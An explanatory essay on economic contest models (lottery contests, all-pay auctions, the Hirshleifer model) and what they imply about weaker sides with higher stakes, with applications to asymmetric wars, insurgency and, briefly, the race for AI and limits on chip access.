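# Weaker contestants with more at stake: contest models, asymmetric wars and the AI race

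## Ability, stakes and resolve in a contest

In economics, a contest is a rivalry in which each side spends effort, money or even lives to raise its chance of winning a prize, and cannot recover them even if it wins. Firms spend on research to win a patent, politicians campaign for office, and states fight over territory. Economists have built a large body of theory about contests. Biologists have built a similar one about fights between animals, and political scientists study wars and crises in much the same terms.

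The more capable side in a contest usually wins, but the less capable side sometimes wins by trying harder. *Effort levels in contests with two asymmetric players* (Baik, 1994) shows that this can happen without luck or a mistake by the favourite. In its model, two players each choose their best effort given the other's, and the less able player exerts more effort and becomes the likelier winner if he values the prize highly enough relative to his opponent.

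People use the idea that higher stakes can offset weakness to explain why small states have beaten large ones, and why a state with fewer nuclear weapons might still get its way in a crisis. The idea also bears on whether a state that is behind in artificial intelligence would race harder than the state in front. All of these arguments depend on distinguishing four things that people confuse in everyday talk: how able a side is, how much it has at stake, how much it spends and how much punishment it will take.

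### Ability and the cost of effort

Baik measures effort in the same units as the prize, so players can compare the two. A player's ability is how much each unit of effort counts towards winning. In his model, if two players make the same effort, one with twice the other's ability has a two in three chance of winning, and one with three times the ability has a three in four chance.

The cost of effort is separate from ability. Better rifles give an army more ability, while being able to raise and feed a battalion for half the price lowers its cost of effort. Political scientists tend to use the looser term "capabilities" for both, along with the size of a state's budget and population.

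### What a contestant has at stake

A contestant's stake is the value to it of winning minus the value to it of losing, so a stake can be large because the prize is large or because defeat would be terrible. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, the biologists Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) write that one animal may have more to gain by winning "or, equivalently, more to lose by accepting defeat". Their example is the owner of a territory, which has already explored the ground, settled boundaries with its neighbours and built a nest, so it gives up more by retreating than an intruder does.

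A contestant's stake is the difference between what it gets by winning and what it gets by losing. Suppose one contestant gains 100 if it wins and loses 200 if it is beaten, while another gains 300 if it wins and loses nothing if it is beaten. Both have a stake of 300. Extra effort that raises the chance of winning by ten percentage points is worth 30 to either of them, so if they are alike in other respects they will spend the same amount. But if each spends 50 and has an even chance, the first can expect to end up 100 worse off than if there had been no contest, and the second 100 better off. The gap would still be 200 at any other chance of winning, as long as it was the same for both, because the first would lose 200 if beaten and the second would lose nothing.

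Effort alone therefore does not reveal a contestant's motive. A rival may spend heavily because it is greedy for the prize or afraid of losing. The difference matters to anyone who wants the rival to spend less, because making defeat less bad lowers a frightened rival's stake but not a greedy one's.

The equivalence depends on conditions that real cases often break. It assumes that a contestant cannot avoid the loss by staying out. This is true of an invaded country, because refusing to fight means losing, but a firm can decline to enter a risky tender, and would do so if the tender offered even odds of gaining 100 or losing 200. The equivalence also assumes that players are risk-neutral, as Baik's are, meaning that they care only about the average result. It can also fail when a contest has several rounds. Drugov and Ryvkin (2020), in *Hunting for the discouragement effect in contests*,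 point to a model by Alan Gelder in which a trailing player makes a "last stand" if losing carries a penalty and the players give less weight to the future. The likely reason is that a later loss hurts less than a loss today, so a trailing player will fight harder to delay it.

The less able side does not necessarily have the larger stake. In Baik's example, an established monopolist and a newcomer compete for the patent on a new product. If the monopoly is worth 100 and two firms sharing the market would earn 40 each, the monopolist's stake is 60, because winning the patent lets it keep 100 instead of falling to 40. The newcomer's stake is 40, because it earns nothing without the patent. Baik adds that the monopolist may well be the abler firm too.

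### The discouragement effect

Economists usually predict that badly matched contestants will both try less. The weaker one has little chance of winning, so it gains little from each extra unit of effort and saves its effort for something else. The favourite expects this and eases off, since it can win with less work. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and have used it to argue for handicaps, separate leagues and other ways of levelling the field.

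A gap in ability can greatly reduce how much both players spend. In the simplest lottery-style contest, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total effort after adjusting for ability. Two equally able players with the same stake each spend a quarter of that stake. If one has four times the ability of the other, each spends 16 per cent, and if it has nine times the ability, each spends 9 per cent. With equal stakes, the two always spend the same amount in this model, so the less able player loses more often only because its effort counts for less.

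Drugov and Ryvkin reviewed the common models in which each player chooses effort once and concluded that the effect has no robust theoretical foundation there. Only one model, in two mathematically equivalent versions, matches the textbook account exactly, and the lottery contest just described is one of those versions. In the other models they examined where only the gap between the players matters, the players' efforts move in opposite directions as that gap widens. In both of their examples of this kind, the abler player tries harder and the less able one tries less, so total effort may fall or rise.

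Evidence from sport is also mixed. Drugov and Ryvkin list studies in which a star's presence worsened other competitors' performance in golf and chess, and studies in which it improved performance in sprinting, track and field, and swimming. *Tournaments, Contestant Heterogeneity and Performance* (2024) reports that the abler player in darts does not ease off, although the standard model predicts this, possibly because that player fails to foresee that the weaker one will ease off. A less able contestant therefore probably can't rely on the favourite to ease off.

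A higher stake counteracts discouragement. Baik found that a player always spends more as the prize becomes worth more to them. The opponent also spends more while that player is the underdog, but starts to cut back once that player becomes the favourite.

Economics papers on contests differ in what they mean by a "weak" player. Baik means the player with less ability, which is the ordinary meaning and the one that matters for wars and technology races. Many other papers use a broader definition, such as the one Drugov and Ryvkin quote from a well-known survey by Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, in which a weaker player is one "with higher unit costs of effort or a lower value of winning". Economists group the two because halving a player's unit cost of effort changes its choices in exactly the same way as doubling the value it places on the prize. But this means that a theorem about the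 "weaker" player giving up may be about a player who simply cares less about winning. Applied to a small country fighting for its survival against a large, half-interested one, such a theorem predicts that the large country will give up.

### Resolve is not the same as stakes

Resolve is how much loss or risk a side will accept before it gives up, though definitions vary slightly. An article in War on the Rocks uses the political scientist Jonathan Mercer's definition, the extent to which a state will risk war to achieve its objectives. SMA's *Resolve in International Politics* (2019), a note on a talk by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer, defines it as the ability to stand firm while others back down. Under all these definitions, resolve is a quality of a side, whereas the stake is what that side would win or lose.

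In the contest models, each player spends what its stake justifies, so two players with the same stake, ability and costs show the same resolve. People vary more than this. In *Resolve in international politics*, the slides of that talk, Kertzer (2019) describes resolve as an interaction of stakes and the traits psychologists use to explain willpower in daily life: patience, attitudes to risk, self-control and a concern for honour. He ran a laboratory experiment and a survey experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, changing the features of a military intervention and measuring the traits of the people who judged it. He found that traits were especially important. Kertzer's *Resolve, Time, and Risk* (2017) reports more narrowly that patience and attitudes to risk help to explain which costs of war matter most to which people.

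Two cases show how much resolve can differ. In an abstract for a talk at UCSB, Kertzer contrasts France, which stayed in the First World War after nearly a third of a million of its soldiers were killed, wounded or missing at Verdun alone, with the United States, which halted its operations in Somalia after 18 soldiers died in Mogadishu. Much of that contrast is surely due to stakes, since France was fighting an invader on its own soil and the United States had no comparable interest in Somalia.

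Vietnam is harder to explain that way. American strategists assumed that the communist forces would reach a "breaking point" after enough punishment, but they did not. In 1974, Andrew Mack attributed their persistence to the war mattering much more to them than to the Americans. Mueller, in *The Search for the "Breaking Point" in Vietnam*, was less sure that stakes could explain it. He found that the communists had accepted military losses that, relative to population, were almost unprecedented in modern history, and stressed that they did so for a goal far from central to their state's survival. If he was right about the goal, anyone who predicted their resolve from their stake would have badly underestimated it.

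### Seeing resolve in advance

An outsider can count a side's ships, soldiers and factories, but cannot observe its breaking point until it gives up. Even then, the winner's breaking point remains unknown, because the winner might have continued for another month or another decade.

Each side also has a reason to exaggerate. Maynard Smith and Parker analysed this in animals that bluff about their size, for example with a mane that makes its owner look bigger without making it a better fighter. Bluffing spreads through the population if opponents cannot tell the mane from real bulk, but if they can, most populations end up responding to real fighting ability. Claiming to be determined is easier than growing a mane, and the claim is harder to check.

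In *How Do Observers Assess Resolve?* (2021), Kertzer, Jonathan Renshon and Keren Yarhi-Milo asked ordinary Americans to judge resolve in a hypothetical crisis, varying many of its features at once. Respondents relied heavily on stakes, capabilities, past behaviour, and signals such as threats and troop movements. A version with 89 current and former members of the Israeli parliament gave very similar results. If people take a strong army as a sign of a strong will, they will tend to underrate the resolve of a poorly armed opponent with a great deal to lose, which is the opponent whose resolve matters most. Committees do not obviously judge better. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Carly Wayne, Mitsuru Mukaigawara, Kertzer and Marcus Holmes found that groups start with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals do and revise them less when new information arrives. Those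 higher estimates would guard against underrating a poorly armed opponent, but only by coincidence.

### Inventing resolve afterwards

After a contest, the problem is that resolve is too easy to find. When a less capable state wins a war, scholars can credit its greater resolve and then cite the victory as evidence of that resolve. This explanation cannot fail, because it attributes to resolve whatever capabilities leave unexplained. Kertzer calls resolve "our favorite explanatory variable". In a sentence from his book *Resolve in International Politics*, quoted in the New York Journal of Books' review, he complains that scholars "infer it tautologically from the outcomes" they want it to explain.

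To avoid circular reasoning, researchers need to measure resolve, or the stakes and traits that produce it, without looking at who won. Kertzer did this for great powers' military interventions between 1946 and 2003 and reports that resolve still mattered, which is evidence that it helps explain outcomes to some extent. But great powers were mostly the more capable side in the wars they chose to enter, so this evidence bears more directly on why the strong give up than on why the weak hold on.

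The reviewer doubts that resolve matters for weak countries, citing Tibet, which has no chance of asserting its resolve against China, and Iran, whose leaders cannot reverse American sanctions. The review also mentions the Soviet defeat in Afghanistan, which counts against this view. But Tibet is a fair example. Determined peoples who lost get far less attention than those who won, so anyone who starts from a list of famous upsets will overestimate what determination can do.

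## How higher stakes offset weakness

In the lottery contest, a model the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, effort earns tickets and a random draw picks the winner. The abler side gets more tickets for each unit of effort, but a side with a third of its rival's ability has an even chance of winning if it has three times as much at stake.

### The lottery contest

Each side has a stake V, an ability a and a cost c for each unit of effort, and it chooses how much effort x to make. Side 1 wins with probability

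p₁ = (a₁x₁)^r / [(a₁x₁)^r + (a₂x₂)^r]

and side 2 wins with probability p₂ = 1 − p₁. The exponent r is the decisiveness of the contest. Suppose one side's effort, after adjusting for ability, is twice the other's. That side wins 59 per cent of the time if r is 0.5, 67 per cent if r is 1 and 80 per cent if r is 2.

A one per cent increase in side 1's effort costs it one per cent of what it already spends, and raises its chance of winning by about r × p₁ × p₂ percentage points. It keeps adding effort until the extra cost equals the extra chance multiplied by its stake. This happens when

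c₁x₁ = r p₁ p₂ V₁

and the same reasoning for side 2 gives c₂x₂ = r p₁ p₂ V₂. When both equations hold, neither side can do better by changing its effort. Economists call this a pure-strategy equilibrium, "pure" because neither side chooses its effort at random.

The term r p₁ p₂ appears in both equations, so the ratio of the two sides' spending equals the ratio of their stakes, whatever their abilities. Spending one per cent more raises either side's chance of winning by the same amount, so the side that gains more from winning spends more.

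Dividing one side's chance by the other's gives the odds:

p₁/p₂ = [(a₁V₁/c₁) / (a₂V₂/c₂)]^r

A side's effective strength is its stake times its ability, divided by its unit cost of effort. Tripling the stake therefore improves a side's chances as much as tripling its ability or cutting its unit cost by two thirds. Only raising the stake, though, makes it spend more relative to its rival.

In principle, an outsider could use this to estimate each side's stakes by comparing their budgets. That would only work if both sides could spend as much as they wanted, and a poor state may already be spending all it has.

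### A worked example

Suppose r is 1 and a unit of effort costs 1 for both sides. The leader is three times as able as the laggard and has a stake of 100. The last column of the table is the leader's expected gain from fighting rather than conceding, minus the cost of its effort.

| Laggard's stake | Leader spends | Laggard spends | Laggard's chance of winning | Leader's gain from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
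| 100 | 18.75 | 18.75 | 25% | 56.25 |
| 300 | 25 | 75 | 50% | 25 |
| 600 | 22.2 | 133.3 | 67% | 11.1 |
| 1,200 | 16 | 192 | 80% | 4 |

With equal stakes, the laggard wins one time in four. A stake of 300 exactly offsets its lower ability. Beyond that, each further improvement in its chances requires a larger increase in its stake. To win nine times in ten, it would need a stake of 2,700 and would spend 243 against the leader's 9.

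The leader's effort is greatest when each side has an even chance of winning, because p₁ × p₂ is largest then. Raising the laggard's stake beyond that point reduces the leader's effort, although in this example that effort never falls to zero.

Changing the leader's stake has a different effect. Baik found that an underdog spends less when the favourite's stake rises. If the leader's stake doubles to 200 while the laggard's stays at 100, the leader's spending rises to 24.5, the laggard's falls from 18.75 to 12.2, and the laggard's chance of winning falls to 14 per cent.

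The laggard's odds improve only if its stake rises relative to the leader's, so a high stake helps it less if it also alarms the leader and raises the leader's stake. If each side comes to fear the other's victory and both stakes triple, both will spend three times as much and the odds will not change.

Lower decisiveness weakens the effect of both ability and stakes. If r is 0.5, the laggard in the example wins 37 per cent of the time with a stake of 100, which is better than before, but only 59 per cent of the time with a stake of 600.

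### When one side gives up

The equations above assume that both sides prefer fighting to conceding. Side 1's expected gain from fighting, net of effort, is p₁V₁(1 − r p₂), which is positive only if its rival's chance of winning, p₂, is below 1/r. This always holds if r is 1 or less, so both sides fight however badly matched they are. If r is between 1 and 2, the underdog may do better by conceding.

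Pecorino (2018), in *Bridge Burning and Escape Routes*, derives this condition for a model that explicitly includes the loss each side suffers in defeat. In terms of effective strength, a pure-strategy equilibrium exists only if

r ≤ 1 + (lower effective strength / higher effective strength)^r

If r is 1.2, one side can have up to 3.8 times the other's effective strength before the other gives up. If r is 1.5, the limit is about 1.6 times, and if r is 2, the two must be exactly equal. Beyond the limit, the disadvantaged side does best by randomising between no effort and a substantial one, and on average it gains nothing. Pecorino therefore assumes that the disadvantaged side will concede if entering the contest has any cost. As r grows still larger, the contest becomes more like one in which the side that makes the greater effort always wins.

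High decisiveness hurts a laggard with an ordinary stake and helps one with a very large stake. In the worked example, when r is increased from 1 to 1.5, the laggard concedes if its stake is below about 189, and the leader concedes if the laggard's stake is above about 476. At r = 1, neither concedes at any stake.

It also matters who moves first. Fonseca (2007), in *An experimental investigation of asymmetric contests*, covers the case where r is 1, the stakes are equal, and the abler side commits its effort before the other chooses. If the abler side is at least twice as able, it commits just enough effort to make entry pointless for its rival. The model can be extended to unequal stakes. In the worked example, the leader would keep out a laggard with a stake of 100 by committing 33.3, but a laggard with a stake above 150 would still enter. If the laggard's stake were 600, the leader would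 commit only 12.5 and the laggard would win three times in four.

### Burning bridges

If a higher stake makes a side fight harder, a weak side might try to raise its own stake. Thomas Schelling, an economist and nuclear strategist, gave the classic example of an army that burns the bridge behind it. The army can no longer retreat, so it will fight desperately, and an enemy who understands this may decide not to attack.

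In Pecorino's model, a side burns its bridges by deliberately increasing what it loses if defeated. It suffers that loss whether it is beaten or concedes, and its opponent sees what it has done before deciding whether to fight.

Burning bridges usually leaves the side that does it worse off. In the worked example with r equal to 1, suppose that the laggard would gain 100 by winning and lose nothing if beaten. It has a 25 per cent chance of winning and spends 18.75, so its expected gain is 6.25. If it burns its bridges so that it would lose 200 if beaten, its stake rises to 300 and its chance of winning doubles to 50 per cent. But it also spends 75 and has an even chance of losing 200, so its expected result is a loss of 125. Pecorino proves that burning bridges always lowers the payoff of the side that does it, as long as both sides keep fighting.

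Adding to its own losses from defeat helps a laggard only if this makes the opponent concede, which requires r above 1 and a large enough added loss. A smaller one leaves the laggard worse off than none. With r equal to 1.5, the same leader is evenly matched against a laggard that would gain 300 by winning and lose nothing by being beaten, and the laggard's expected gain is 37.5. If the laggard adds a loss of 100, its chance of winning rises to 61 per cent, but its expected gain falls to just below zero. If it adds a loss of 180, the leader concedes and the laggard collects the whole 300.

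Pecorino notes that burning bridges could also work with r below 1 if entering the contest had a large fixed cost or if a side could raise its own losses without limit. However, he assumes that a side's loss from burning its bridges does not benefit the enemy. That may be about right in a single battle, but in a long war an army trapped against a river is a prize for the enemy, which then has more reason to fight. Pecorino also cites experiments by Jeremy Yip and colleagues in which trash talk before a contest motivated the opponent to try harder.

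The opposite tactic, which people associate with Sun Tzu, is to leave the enemy a way out. This lowers the enemy's stake at no direct cost to the side that offers it. Suppose r is 1 again, the laggard has 100 to gain and nothing to lose, and the leader's stake of 100 consists of 50 to gain and 50 to lose. If the laggard can guarantee that the leader will lose nothing if defeated, the leader's stake falls to 50 and it cuts its spending from 18.75 to 12. The laggard's chance of winning rises from 25 to 40 per cent. The laggard's expected gain rises from 6.25 to 16, and the leader's rises from 6.25 to 18.

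Pecorino shows that leaving an opponent a way out always benefits both sides as long as both keep fighting. His example is offering asylum to dictators, who may cling to power because they expect to be prosecuted if they step down. Making such an offer believable is hard. Some versions of Sun Tzu's advice involve ambushing the enemy on the way out, and an enemy who knows this would be foolish to take that route.

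### What the exchange rate depends on

In the lottery contest, a higher stake offsets lower ability one for one, but this depends on how the model represents ability. The lottery multiplies each side's effort by its ability, whereas Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues (2013), in *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking*, treat ability as an exponent on effort. Each side's effort then depends on its exponent as well as its stake, so the abler side exerts more effort even when the stakes are equal. A high stake can still make up for low ability, but no longer one for one. They call the contest "balanced" when one player's strength exactly offsets the other's motivation.

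Valuing the prize more may also give the weaker side no advantage if the loser can buy the prize from the winner, another case that Dari-Mattiacci and colleagues consider. Suppose that a patent is worth 300 to the laggard and 100 to the leader, and that the leader would sell it to the laggard for 200. The leader gains 200 by winning. The laggard ends up with the patent either way, but has to pay 200 for it if it loses, so its stake is also 200. With equal stakes and three times the ability, the leader wins three times in four. The odds are the same at any resale price that both would accept. Firms sell patents, but a state that has lost its capital can rarely buy it back.

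The weakest contestant does worse when it faces more than one rival. *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026) solves the lottery contest with r equal to 1 for any number of players. Against two leaders like the one in the worked example, a laggard with a stake of 150 or less makes no effort, although it would compete against one such leader whatever its own stake. With a stake of 300 it wins one time in three, and with 600 it wins three times in five.

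Díaz-García and colleagues also ask how a coordinator should motivate two subordinates competing against an outsider. They find that the subordinate with the higher unit cost of effort should get the higher stake. In their numerical example, the subordinates' unit costs are 10 and 3 and the outsider's is 9. If everyone's stake is 1, the coordinator's side wins 82 per cent of the time. Raising the high-cost subordinate's stake to about 1.44 and lowering the other's to about 0.79 increases this to 91 per cent. However, the coordinator in this model does not bear the cost of its subordinates' effort. In the example, their combined cost rises by about twice as much as the coordinator's expected winnings, so a coordinator who had to bear that cost would prefer not to change the stakes.

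### Do badly matched contestants try less?

Part of Drugov and Ryvkin's case against the discouragement effect concerns stakes. Only relative ability matters, since doubling both sides' abilities changes nothing. But with stakes, absolute size matters too, because doubling both sides' stakes doubles both sides' effort. It is therefore unclear what widening a gap in stakes means.

Suppose two equally able players compete in a lottery contest with r equal to 1. If each has a stake of 100, they spend 50 in total. Raising one player's stake to 300 makes the contest unequal but increases total spending to 75. If both had started with a stake of 200, they would have spent 100 in total, and moving to stakes of 100 and 300 would have reduced that to 75. Inequality therefore seems to discourage spending only in the second comparison, although both end in the same contest. The first comparison is the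 relevant one for a laggard whose stake rises while nothing else changes.

Drugov and Ryvkin also give an example in which a gap in ability raises total effort, but only slightly. The players' ability ratings can differ by only about 13 per cent before the abler one is certain to win, and at that point total effort has risen by less than 1 per cent. The example also shows that an equal percentage difference in stakes does not always offset a gap in ability. If the abler player's effort counts for 21 per cent more than the other's, the less able player needs a stake about 46 per cent higher to have an even chance. In the lottery contest, a stake 21 per cent higher would be enough.

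Sometimes weaker contestants try harder without having more at stake. Giebe and Gürtler (2024), in *Player strength and effort in contests*, analyse contests between three or more players who differ in how well they tend to perform. Abler players try harder when there is one prize for the best performer, but less able players try harder when everyone except the worst performer gets the same prize. For example, if three athletes compete for two places on a team, the best is fairly safe and can relax, while the worst is in danger of finishing last, so extra training is worth more to her.

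When a contest has several identical prizes, players of middling ability may try hardest. A weak contestant may therefore work harder than a strong one because of the number of prizes, even if the weak one doesn't care more about winning.

This does not carry over to contests between two players. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler found in *Simple equilibria in general contests* (2022) that when two players of unequal ability compete for one prize, they make the same effort in a broad family of models that includes the lottery contest. In those models, the less able player will make more effort than the other only if something else differs, such as the stakes.

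### Laboratory tests

Fonseca tested the effect of unequal ability with groups of ten people at Royal Holloway, University of London. In each of 30 rounds, every participant received 300 units of experimental currency and could spend any part of it bidding for a prize of 200 against a randomly chosen opponent. Each unit bought coloured balls in a bag, and the computer drew one ball to decide the winner. In some sessions both players got one ball per unit, while in others one player got seven and the other got three.

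In theory, players with unequal ability should have bid 42 each, and evenly matched players should have bid 50. In the last ten rounds, the less able players bid 61.35 on average and the abler ones bid 62.08, a difference that was not statistically significant. Evenly matched players bid 85.40. Players bid far more than predicted, but the two predictions about relative effort held up. Players with unequal ability but equal stakes bid about the same amount as each other, and less than evenly matched players.

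The less able players' bids varied widely around the average. In those last ten rounds, about a third of their bids were 20 or less. About a sixth were above 120, compared with only 4 per cent of the abler players' bids. Some gave up, and others fought much harder than they should have in theory. The less able players' expected profit in these rounds was under 3 units, when it should have been 18.

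One explanation is that people enjoy winning, which would make their stake larger than the prize. The evenly matched players bid as though the prize were worth about 340 units, and the unequal players as though it were worth about 290. The actual prize was 200 units, or 20 pence, which makes this explanation more plausible, since the pleasure of beating a stranger could easily be worth more than that. That pleasure would matter much less in a contest over a large sum or a country's independence.

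Fonseca also had the abler player bid first in some sessions. The abler player should have bid 86 and the other player should have given up, but in the last ten rounds the abler players bid only 64 on average. Many of their opponents bid close to zero, but a substantial number responded with very large bids that were bad for both players.

Similar behaviour appears in *Inequality and Competitive Effort* (Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2021), which compared two-player lottery contests in which players had unequal resources, ability or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest with unequal ability, and disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. In a second study that varied the size of the gap, disadvantaged players either gave up or matched their opponents, which the researchers attributed to a desire to win. The model predicts matching when stakes are equal, but at a level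 that falls as the gap widens, and it does not predict giving up entirely when r is 1. Fallucchi, Fatas and colleagues (2018) also found, contrary to several theories, that contests involving groups with unequal members produced more effort than contests between uniform groups.

These experiments mostly concern ability. Davis and Reilly (1998), in *Do too many cooks always spoil the stew?*, tested unequal stakes, both in lotteries and in auctions that the highest bidder always wins. In some of their contests, a buyer could bid to stop the other players from capturing a monopoly profit at the buyer's expense. The buyer has the highest stake because, in the standard economic account, a monopoly costs its customers more than it earns the monopolist.

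Adding the buyer reduced the social cost of the contests, as predicted, but the cost was consistently higher than predicted. Fonseca reports that players bid above the equilibrium in both kinds of contest, but by less when one player had a higher stake. Individual bids still departed markedly from the predictions, and Davis and Reilly found that the buyers' bids departed most. The theory was therefore least accurate about the player with the most to lose, whose behaviour matters most to the claim that high stakes make up for weakness.

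## Decisive contests and limited resources

The lottery contest favours a less able side in two ways. Any effort gives it some chance of winning, and a side that cares a great deal can spend as much as it wants. In real rivalries, one or both of these assumptions often fail. A firm that files its patent a day late may get nothing, and a poor state can run out of money however badly it wants to win.

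### When the greater effort always wins

In an all-pay auction, every contestant pays its bid whether it wins or loses, and the highest bid, adjusted for ability, is certain to win. The lottery contest approaches this limit as r grows. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, notes that in Lanchester's equations, a standard model of how armies wear each other down, the larger force also always wins after adjusting for fighting effectiveness. Some models of the race to artificial general intelligence come close too, such as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), in which the first side to deploy it takes nearly all the benefit. But a huge prize for coming first makes a contest decisive only if the side that tries harder reliably comes first.

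In an all-pay auction, neither side can settle on a fixed effort, so both must vary it unpredictably. If the leader always made the same effort, the laggard would either slightly exceed it or stay out. If the laggard always stayed out, the leader would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the laggard would start competing again.

In the earlier worked example, the leader is three times as able as the laggard and has a stake of 100. If the laggard's stake is also 100 and a unit of effort still costs each side 1, the laggard will never spend more than 100. The leader can therefore be sure of winning by spending just over 33.3, which leaves it with a gain of 66.7. In equilibrium, every level of effort the leader sometimes chooses, including a tiny one, must give it the same expected gain. A tiny effort costs almost nothing and wins only when the laggard stays out, so the laggard must stay out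 two thirds of the time for that effort to be worth 66.7 to the leader.

In general, the side with the lower effective strength stays out with probability

1 − (lower effective strength / higher effective strength)

and otherwise picks an effort at random, with every level up to a ceiling equally likely. Its rival always competes and spreads its effort evenly over the same range, after adjusting for ability. The disadvantaged side wins half the time when it competes. The laggard with a stake of 100 therefore wins one time in six.

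| Laggard's stake | Laggard stays out | Leader stays out | Leader's average spending | Laggard's average spending | Laggard's chance of winning | Its chance in the lottery contest (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0% | 16.7 | 16.7 | 17% | 25% |
| 300 | 0% | 0% | 50 | 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 600 | 0% | 50% | 25 | 150 | 75% | 67% |
| 1,200 | 0% | 75% | 12.5 | 150 | 88% | 80% |

A stake of 300 still exactly offsets the laggard's lower ability, and the ratio of the two sides' average spending still equals the ratio of their stakes. But being on the wrong side of the break-even point is a greater disadvantage. With a stake of 600, the laggard drives the leader out half the time, and the leader wins only one time in four. The side with the lower effective strength gains nothing on average from competing. When the two are evenly matched, neither gains on average, because each spends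 as much as it expects to win.

The laggard with a stake of 100 enters only one contest in three, but when it does, it spends 50 on average, which is three times the leader's average. An outsider who watched a single contest would probably see it do nothing, and might wrongly conclude that it didn't care.

Making the stakes more unequal also discourages spending more in an all-pay auction than in the lottery contest. If two equally able players each have a stake of 100, raising one stake to 300 increases total spending in the lottery contest but cuts it from 100 to 66.7 in an all-pay auction. Yoon (2017), in *On asymmetry in all-pay auctions*, splits such a change into an increase in the sum of the stakes, which raises spending, and an increase in their inequality, which reduces it. If both players know both stakes, total spending is half the sum of the stakes multiplied by the ratio of the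 lower stake to the higher one.

Discouragement is much weaker if each player knows only its own stake, because a player that can't tell how badly matched it is has less reason to give up. In one of Yoon's examples, each player's stake is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum. Raising one player's maximum increases total spending until that maximum is about 13 times the other player's, after which total spending falls.

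These results assume that the prize is worth the same however hard the sides fight for it, but a war can ruin the territory that both armies want. *Asymmetric All-Pay Auctions with Spillovers* (Betto and Thomas, 2023) allows effort to change the value of winning. There is still only one equilibrium, and at most one side ever stays out. But a player that has higher costs and values the prize less can now gain more than its opponent, and a player may even do better by raising its own costs. Effective strength therefore no longer reliably predicts who benefits from the contest.

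### Steady force against occasional attacks

In both the lottery contest and the all-pay auction, a side that makes no effort loses to any opponent that makes some. Hirshleifer thought this suited an open battlefield where both sides have full information. Where the loser has places to hide, information is poor and the victor gets tired or distracted, he argued that success should depend on the difference between the two efforts and not on their ratio. His formula is

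p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

where k measures how much a given difference matters. A side that makes no effort keeps some chance of success, and extra effort is worth most when the two sides are level.

This allows for peace. If k is 0.04 and both sides have a stake of 100, neither gains by making any effort, although each would spend 25 in the lottery contest. If one side's stake rises to 400, it spends 65.8 and the other side submits, spending nothing. The side that submits still has about a 7 per cent chance of winning, which in a war might represent the part of the country that the victor never controls.

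Hirshleifer left the closer contests unsolved. Ewerhart (2021), in *A Typology of Military Conflict Based on the Hirshleifer Contest*, solved them and found two more outcomes, which he calls insurgency and war. As in the lottery contest, a higher stake makes up for lower ability one for one. But here the absolute size of each side's effective strength also matters, because a side whose effective strength is below a threshold (100 when k is 0.04) never fights.

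In an insurgency, the dominant side commits a steady force. The insurgents usually hold back, but occasionally they attack with a larger force. The steady force is just large enough that the insurgents do equally well by attacking or by doing nothing. They would attack every time if it were smaller and never if it were larger, in which case the dominant side could save money by cutting back.

Suppose k is 0.04, the insurgents' effective strength is 200 and the dominant side's is 2,500. The dominant side makes a steady effort of about 125, adjusted for ability. The insurgents do nothing 97 per cent of the time and attack with an effort of about 169 the other 3 per cent. An attack succeeds 85 per cent of the time, but attacks are so rare that the insurgents' overall chance of winning is only about 3 per cent.

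If the dominant side's stake falls, neither its steady force nor the size of the attacks changes at first, because both depend only on the insurgents' effective strength. But the attacks become more frequent, since a dominant side with less at stake would otherwise trim its force. In the example, the insurgents never attack if the dominant side's effective strength is above about 3,800, and they attack about 4 per cent of the time if it is 2,200.

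At about 2,100, insurgency turns into war, in which both sides vary their effort unpredictably. Ewerhart describes three ways this can happen as the dominant side loses interest. It may start to withdraw from time to time, like a police force that accepts it cannot control some rural areas at all hours. It may occasionally start to commit far more than its usual force. Or its usual force may become a worse choice than slightly more or slightly less. The second happens in the example, so a great power losing interest in a small war might escalate now and then before it leaves.

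When the insurgents' stake rises, by contrast, their attacks become larger as well as more frequent. In principle, an outsider could therefore tell whether the dominant side is losing interest or the insurgents are becoming more committed. But better or cheaper weapons would increase the insurgents' effective strength just as a higher stake would, so larger attacks alone would not show that they cared more. Ewerhart suggests that the North American fur trade, which made firearms affordable for Native Americans, may have turned submission into insurgency.

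Historical cases like this illustrate the model but do not test it. The insurgency result also depends heavily on how luck is distributed. If the distribution is bell-shaped, insurgency occurs over a wide range of stakes. Ewerhart shows that if all amounts of luck within some limits are equally likely, insurgency occurs only when the insurgents' effective strength is exactly at the threshold, which would almost never happen. Even in the example above, insurgency occurs only if the dominant side has more than ten times the insurgents' effective strength.

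The equilibrium also doesn't require armies to deliberately randomise their efforts. Ewerhart shows that if each side makes its best response to the other's past behaviour, the frequencies of their choices converge on the equilibrium.

### When a side cannot afford to try harder

A side with a great deal at stake may be willing to spend far more than it has. In the earlier lottery contest with r equal to 1, a laggard with a stake of 300 or 600 would like to spend several times more than 20. If it can spend only 20, the leader spends about 19, and the laggard wins about 26 per cent of the time at either stake. Without the cap, it would win 50 per cent of the time with a stake of 300 and 67 per cent with a stake of 600.

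The cap starts to bind when the laggard's stake reaches about 104. Raising the stake further does not improve its chances of winning, because a higher stake makes a side more willing to spend but does not give it more resources.

Money then matters more than motivation, but it has diminishing returns. In this example, the laggard's chance of winning is the square root of the ratio of its budget to the leader's effective strength, which is 300. To raise its chance from 26 per cent to 50 per cent, the laggard would need a budget of 75, nearly four times its current one.

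Ability and cost still matter when the budget is fixed. If the laggard doubled its ability, or halved its unit cost so that the same money bought twice the effort, its chance of winning would rise from 26 to 37 per cent. A laggard with limited means should therefore look for cheaper or better ways to compete. Stressing how much it has to lose will not help unless doing so brings in money.

Against a laggard with a stake of 600, the cap raises the leader's expected gain from 11 to 55. A leader may therefore find it easier to restrict a highly motivated rival's resources than to reduce its motivation, which is one way to think about limits on a rival's access to AI chips.

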